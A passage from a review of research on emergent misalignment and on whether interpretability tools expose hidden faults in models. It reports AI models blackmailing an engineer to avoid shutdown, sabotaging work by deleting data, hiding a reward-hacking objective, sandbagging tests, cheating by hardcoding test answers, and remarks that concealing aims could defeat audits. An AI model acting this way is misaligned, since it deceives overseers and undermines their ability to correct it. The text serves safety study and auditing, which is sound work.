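Nadaf tested this by looking for the persona in the Qwen model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated topics overlapped far more than expected by chance, and Nadaf combined them into a small set of shared directions.

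Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding random directions produced none. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

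However, the model without these directions also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing any bad adviser, in which case it doesn't show why training on bad advice about one subject affects behaviour on others. Removing the directions after training reduced misalignment by only 36%, so much of the behaviour may not depend on them once it has formed.

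The toxic persona feature also leaves part of the behaviour unexplained. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, though other features could cause such errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. It is therefore too simple to say that the models became toxic characters, even those in which Wang and colleagues found the feature.

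### Competing accounts

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model's behaviour changes most on questions similar to its training data. They measured the distance between each of 822 questions and the training examples as

distance = 1 − cos(h, m),

where h is the original model's activation for the question and m is its average activation for the training examples. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The closer a question was to the training data, the more hostile the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was almost zero before fine-tuning.

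The researchers also instructed models to act evil and found no consistent relationship between distance and hostility, which they take as evidence against the persona account. Olmo was a large exception to the average, with a correlation of −0.66 under the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. Distance predicts where hostility will appear, which is useful to a tester, but it does not explain why training on flawed code produces hostility instead of more flawed code. Both accounts could be right if fine-tuning strengthens a persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training examples.

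*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. But Wang and colleagues saw the same hostility in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in a model not yet trained to act as an assistant. Loss of safety training may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause.

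The spread may also be a by-product of optimisation, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf examined the first training step and found that insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code labelled as educational, as the persona account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both had in common, and ordinary chat data pushed harder than either, so most of the effect at that stage had nothing to do with malicious intent.

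### Where the effect is weak or absent

Nadaf's experiment also did not reproduce the result that suggested intent mattered. After full training runs on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The model has only 14 billion parameters, and the original contrast may appear only in larger models. The role of intent remains less certain than the first experiment suggested until someone repeats the comparison on more large models.

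Schreiber and Goldstein carried out the broadest replication. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code both times. Three others did so once.

The researchers also tested the models at intervals during training, and repeated the experiment with reckless medical advice:

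| | Insecure code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between model size and misalignment | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Average progress on the task before misalignment appeared | 93% | 38.6% |
| Cases avoidable by stopping early with at least 90% of the skill | 5 of 7 | None |

All 12 models became misaligned after the medical training, so smaller models can also become misaligned. This is less surprising than the result for code, because reckless medical advice is close to test questions about harm and safety.

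For code, Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training once the model has learned the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted this would work, because their Qwen model's coding skill was still improving as misalignment grew. Schreiber and Goldstein considered a model safe if, over 720 answers, it did not differ significantly from a model trained on secure code, but this test could miss rare misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues' results give another reason for caution, since the toxic persona feature became active before any misaligned answers appeared. Comparing how active this feature is before and after training would be a sensible check on a model whose training was stopped early.

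### Whether good behaviour carries over

Training that teaches good behavior might also generalize this broadly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed the models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the decision, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and increasing this data to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers achieved the same result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations were much less like the test, because the user, rather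 than the AI, had to decide what to do.

Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour in separate automated audits, but training on scenarios like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. This result was a poor guide to its general behaviour, because it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

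In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing good behaviour alone. This fits the idea that a model generalises from the character its training examples imply, but the researchers did not test whether persona features were responsible.

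Earlier training also affects what a model learns from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers want. The models adopted different values because they had previously learned from different documents about how they should behave.

Successes like these are not yet typical. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which learned behaviours will generalize.

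Inspecting the training examples does not solve this problem. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

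The hostile models in these studies were experiments, so the harm to users is still hypothetical. Wang and colleagues describe realistic ways such harm could occur, such as mistakes in a company's training data, poisoning by an attacker, or unnoticed cheating that training rewards. But most of the evidence comes from artificial data. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, misaligned answers appeared only when the model had also become slightly incoherent.

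Developers cannot infer how a model will behave in general from the narrow behaviour they trained. After any fine-tuning, they need to test it on unrelated subjects and in several formats, including the format of the training data. Comparing the model's features before and after training can give additional warning, but when Wang and colleagues did this, they already knew what misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that provoked it. Finding an unknown fault is harder, so researchers also run blind audits of models with planted faults.

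## Experiments on whether explanations reveal hidden faults

To test whether explanations reveal faults, researchers need models with known faults. In some experiments, they erase what a network has learned and check whether its explanations change. In others, they plant a fault and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. Explanations have sometimes helped people confirm a fault they suspected, but there is much less evidence that explanations help people find one they didn't suspect.

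### Maps of networks with random weights

An attribution map can only help to debug a network if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps at each stage. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network trained this way can only guess the labels of new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

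Plain gradient maps, which show how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which applies the same idea to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It starts from the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter.

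The results were less clear for methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients, which is closely related to the method DeGrave and colleagues used on COVID-19 detectors, does this. The ε-rule of LRP, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used in the horse study, also does so under certain conditions. For example, a linear model with the score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ has the gradient map (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights change. Multiplying by the input gives (w₁z₁, w₂z₂). If the first pixel is black (value 0), the first entry is 0 whatever the weight. For a white digit on a black background, the map therefore shows the shape of the digit even if the weights are random.

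With photographs, too, a bird's outline stayed visible in these maps after several groups of layers had lost their learned weights. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, no longer had any relation to the original signs, and someone glancing at the picture could easily miss the change.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* may be too harsh on some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Its experiment used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and another shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object each network had learned to name and looked different for a random network. An auditor therefore has to test a method on pictures like the ones it will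 explain. Even then, passing is only a minimum requirement, because the maps in the 2026 watermark experiment highlighted the watermark for networks that had never seen one in training.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The error came from testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher runs 200 tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, about 10 will come out positive by chance.

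*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and even some intervention methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The paper proposes a statistical remedy. Researchers should apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network, score how well each explanation fits, and calculate

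p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1).

A small p means random networks rarely do as well. If 7 of 100 copies match the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below that limit if none of them match, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a layer's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Probes trained to identify parts of speech did significantly better than this baseline only on the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, but a random network also passes on much of what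 is in the words themselves, so a successful probe is weak evidence of what training has added. Glocker and colleagues made the same comparison and showed that race was partly predictable from the features of a random network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Intervention tests can also miss a cause. Suppose a network has two pathways, each of which is enough to produce the answer. Switching off either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. Switching off both would reveal the mistake, so researchers need to test combinations when they suspect a backup.

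### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Finding an unknown fault is harder than confirming a suspected one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured the difference by planting shortcuts in image classifiers. The classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or named dog breeds. For each faulty version, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

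The researchers first used an intervention test to confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to pictures that a network had put in other classes, and measured the share that it then moved to the class linked to the signal. They considered a network faulty if this share was above 85%, and clean if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives results for the hospital tag.

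| Maps compared | Gradient, hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation, hand X-rays | Gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged picture, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clean network on a tagged picture, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and clean networks on an untagged picture | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

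The maps highlighted the tag when a faulty network relied on it (first row), but also when a clean network did not rely on it (second row). For dogs, the clean network's gradient map resembled the tag more than the faulty network's map did. The third row imitates a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at pictures without it. In this case, the guided backpropagation maps of the two networks looked much alike. The gradient maps differed more, but this would rarely help, because users seldom have a clean copy for comparison and a map of an untagged picture cannot point to a tag. With the blurred background, every attribution method performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

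Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how strongly the output depends on that concept. This revealed the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the researchers tested for them specifically. The other kind ranks training pictures by their influence on an answer, and helped only when the researchers chose a test picture that contained the shortcut.

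The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
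| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and used concept activation rejected the faulty classifier. Explanations still had some effect on the others, who rated it about 3, while people without an explanation rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who is unsure may approve a faulty model.

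A fault is much easier to find when the auditor already suspects its cause. Suppose 2% of pictures have a tag and an auditor looks at 20 maps at random. The chance that at least one comes from a tagged picture is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the auditor must then recognise the highlighted tag as a problem. An auditor who already suspects the tag can pick 20 tagged pictures, erase the tag from each and compare the model's answers before and after, much as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped side markers.

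*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion. It introduced a score for comparing different types of explanation and argued that some types may reveal unknown shortcuts. The two papers agree that the type of explanation matters, so a company can't assume that every heatmap will reveal hidden faults.

### Clinicians with a biased model

A clinician has less time than an auditor and usually sees one case at a time. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

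Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate in three of those six, and the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated pneumonia as very likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

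| Help from AI | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps did not clearly help clinicians who used the biased model. Clinicians were about 2 percentage points more accurate when they saw a heatmap, but the uncertainty range runs from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. Even with heatmaps, they were 9.1 points less accurate than without any AI.

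The heatmaps did highlight irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from them, a clinician had to notice that the model was responding to bone, infer that it was using age, and discount its answer. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Highlighting did help in the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, but there radiologists were looking for lung lesions, which they could check by eye.

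The study used written cases rather than real patients and tested only one kind of explanation. Still, its results cast doubt on rules that rely on clinicians to catch biased models. Before anyone used the model, a hospital could have found the age bias by comparing the model's errors for patients under and over 80.

### Similar predictions, different explanations

Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff working paper, trained sets of neural networks to predict credit card defaults and stock returns. The networks in a set made similar predictions but had different explanations, whether they differed in size or layout or only in the random numbers from which training started. Simpler models that people can read directly were about as accurate and had stable explanations.

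The explanations were estimates of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default with no information about an applicant, 20% given only their debts, 14% given only their late payments, and 30% given both. Debts add 10 points if they come first and 16 if second, an average of 13. Late payments add 4 or 10, an average of 7. The two values sum to the full increase of 20 points.

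If a retrained copy predicted the same 30% but attributed 7 points to debts and 13 to late payments, the lender would give the applicant a different main reason. Kumar and colleagues warn that a company could train several models and present whichever explanation is most likely to satisfy its internal reviewers. An applicant could not detect this.

Unstable explanations can still be faithful, because two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways. Kumar and colleagues did not establish how much of the instability came from the networks and how much from the method used to estimate Shapley values. An intervention test could separate the two. If lowering an applicant's debts changes the prediction much more in one network than in the other, the networks themselves differ.

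### Blind audits of language models

More encouraging evidence comes from blind audits, in which researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. It also mentions another contest, in which auditors who could only send models messages and read the replies failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Access to a model's internals may therefore matter for some faults.

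People can't repeat such a contest once they know the answer. *AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Its 56 language models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. All received further training not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

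The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them uses the network's internals. They use a second model to write many varied prompts, such as prompts that make the audited model continue a plain text or write the user's next message instead of its own.

Tools that read or change a model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty lowered overall success the most, to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

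The internal tools clearly helped in some cases. For one model with a planted bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards regulation. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with the best prompting tools. Another model wrote programs that cheated by including the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An explanation can therefore contain the right clue without leading the auditor to the fault, though a more capable agent might have made better use of the clue.

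*AuditBench* allows ten guesses and every model in it has a planted behaviour, so its success rates do not measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested models without a planted fault. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models in about 2,100 conversations, and one researcher then had two hours to examine the results.

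The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each of the three saboteurs. The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had detected suspicious behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of other conversations hid this. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

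This supports careful inspection by people, but mostly of what a model does rather than of its activations. The task was also fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues note that models that conceal their aims or recognise when they are being tested could be much harder to catch.

### Faults that nobody planted

Training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, so a tool that finds planted faults could still fail on natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model was wrong in only one of 30,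 which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

They collected many such experiments and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict from the original conversation whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours.

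The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor steer or edit the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against passively reading activations, but not against intervening on the model.

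That tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English. One part writes a description of an activation h, and another reconstructs the activation as ĥ from the description alone. Training rewards a small difference between h and ĥ. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can allow an accurate reconstruction without being true, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

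Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before it answered "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the replacement should not have changed the answer to "Sacramento". Anthropic's researchers also intervene on activations to test the descriptions that natural language autoencoders give of them, but Šekrst and Geld argue that these tests often show only that an activation affects the output, not that its description is right. They see the same weakness in what models write about themselves, because a language model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of the computation that produces its answer.

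### Whether most neurons are already readable

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and similar tools because they thought that individual units, or neurons, were too tangled to interpret. Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, helped develop that view, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026, he argues that it was largely a mistake. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to have nothing in common. Cammarata now thinks that it detected a V shape found in both.

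The essay attributes the unreadable neurons in that classifier to its layout and to weak tools, rather than to superposition. After ordinary improvements to the layout, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting strongly positive and strongly negative outputs separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

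Cammarata argues that many of the apparently unrelated jobs develop step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher includes.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly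 changed the state of the field. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The figures of 90% and 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them together produce an answer. The essay is also consistent with the toy experiments on superposition, in which researchers forced networks to store more features than the networks had dimensions.

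If Cammarata is right, auditors could examine a network directly, without the risk that a sparse autoencoder misrepresents it. But labels for single neurons need to be checked against random mixtures of neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues did, because those mixtures also seemed to have meanings. To test whether the labels help with safety, researchers could give them to only some of the auditors in a blind audit and see whether those auditors find more faults than the rest.

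### A practical standard

Anyone who claims that an explanation method finds faults should demonstrate this on a model with a planted fault that the auditor doesn't know about. The test should also include clean models, to measure how often the method raises false alarms. An intervention test should confirm each reported fault, and the method should do better than testing the model's outputs alone.

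Liu and Yang (2026) came close to this standard in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained eight models on data from a large trial of stroke patients and made three faulty copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group by 1.0 in log-odds, which would turn a predicted risk of 30% into 13.6%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an implausible jump, for example at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could enter invented patients and see the predictions, but could not look inside the models. Liu and Yang instructed it to look for problems but did not mention planted faults.

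It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported many other problems. A program checked 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described real patterns that were too small to count, while 15% of all the checked reports described patterns the program could not find in the model. A hospital that acted on every report would waste much of its effort and might change things that were not wrong.

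Access to the weights made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of two of the clean neural networks reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not. These were small models with 25 inputs, so the result may not carry over to language models.

An accurate description of a model was also an unreliable way to learn about the disease. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed in the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

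To compare explanations with plain testing, Liu and Yang wrote a script that searched the models' predictions for faults. It found all 24, but they wrote it knowing which three kinds of fault to look for, information that GPT-6 Astra did not have. A fair comparison would give both the same information. It would also include kinds of fault that the script's writers did not expect, because explanations could add the most there.
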